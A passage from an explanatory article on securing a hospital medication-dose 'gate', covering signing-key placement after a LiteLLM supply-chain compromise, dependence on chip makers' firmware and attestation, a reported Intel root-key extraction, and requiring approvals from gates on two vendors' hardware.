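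Since November, LiteLLM has signed its releases without a stored key, so attackers can no longer steal a long-lived signing key. But an attacker who controls the release system, as one did in October, could still use it to sign malicious code.

### Keeping policy keys outside the enclave

Sharma's design keeps the keys that sign policies outside the enclave. A tampered gate could still ignore the signed limit, but it couldn't corrupt the other gates.

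The LiteLLM malware took every credential it could find. If it had entered a gate that held the policy key, the attackers could have signed a new limit of 1.5 and sent it to every hospital, and even untampered gates would have applied it. If the policy key is kept elsewhere, the malware can harm only the gates it infects. The supplier can recover by replacing those gates and their order-signing keys, and can keep using the same policy key.

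The machine that holds the policy key then becomes a target too. It can be much simpler than a gate, since it only has to sign occasional limit changes, not process patients' orders.

### Why the chip maker still has to be trusted

These remedies can cover most of the chain down to the firmware. The pharmacy still depends on the manufacturer's closed firmware and signing keys, and it can't check whether a finished chip matches its design. A public log could show which firmware version everyone received, but not whether that version is malicious.

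Unmitigated Risk reports that in March 2026 the researcher Mark Ermolov extracted a root key from Gemini Lake, a low-power Intel chip for consumer devices. The key protects secrets fused into the chip, so no update can repair the damage. Nobody has demonstrated the same attack on current server processors.

Intel's Trust Authority service checks attestations so that customers don't have to rely on a cloud provider to verify its own machines. But if they use it for a gate on an Intel processor, they rely on Intel both to make the hardware and to check its attestations.

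For most hospitals, trusting the chip maker is reasonable, since AMD and Intel have no evident motive to raise a child's dose. A verifier that can't rely on a single manufacturer could require approval from two gates, one on AMD hardware and one on Intel's. A dishonest or compromised manufacturer could then forge only one of the approvals. The supplier would have to build and maintain two images, and both gates would still permit the overdose if the images came from the same tampered source code.
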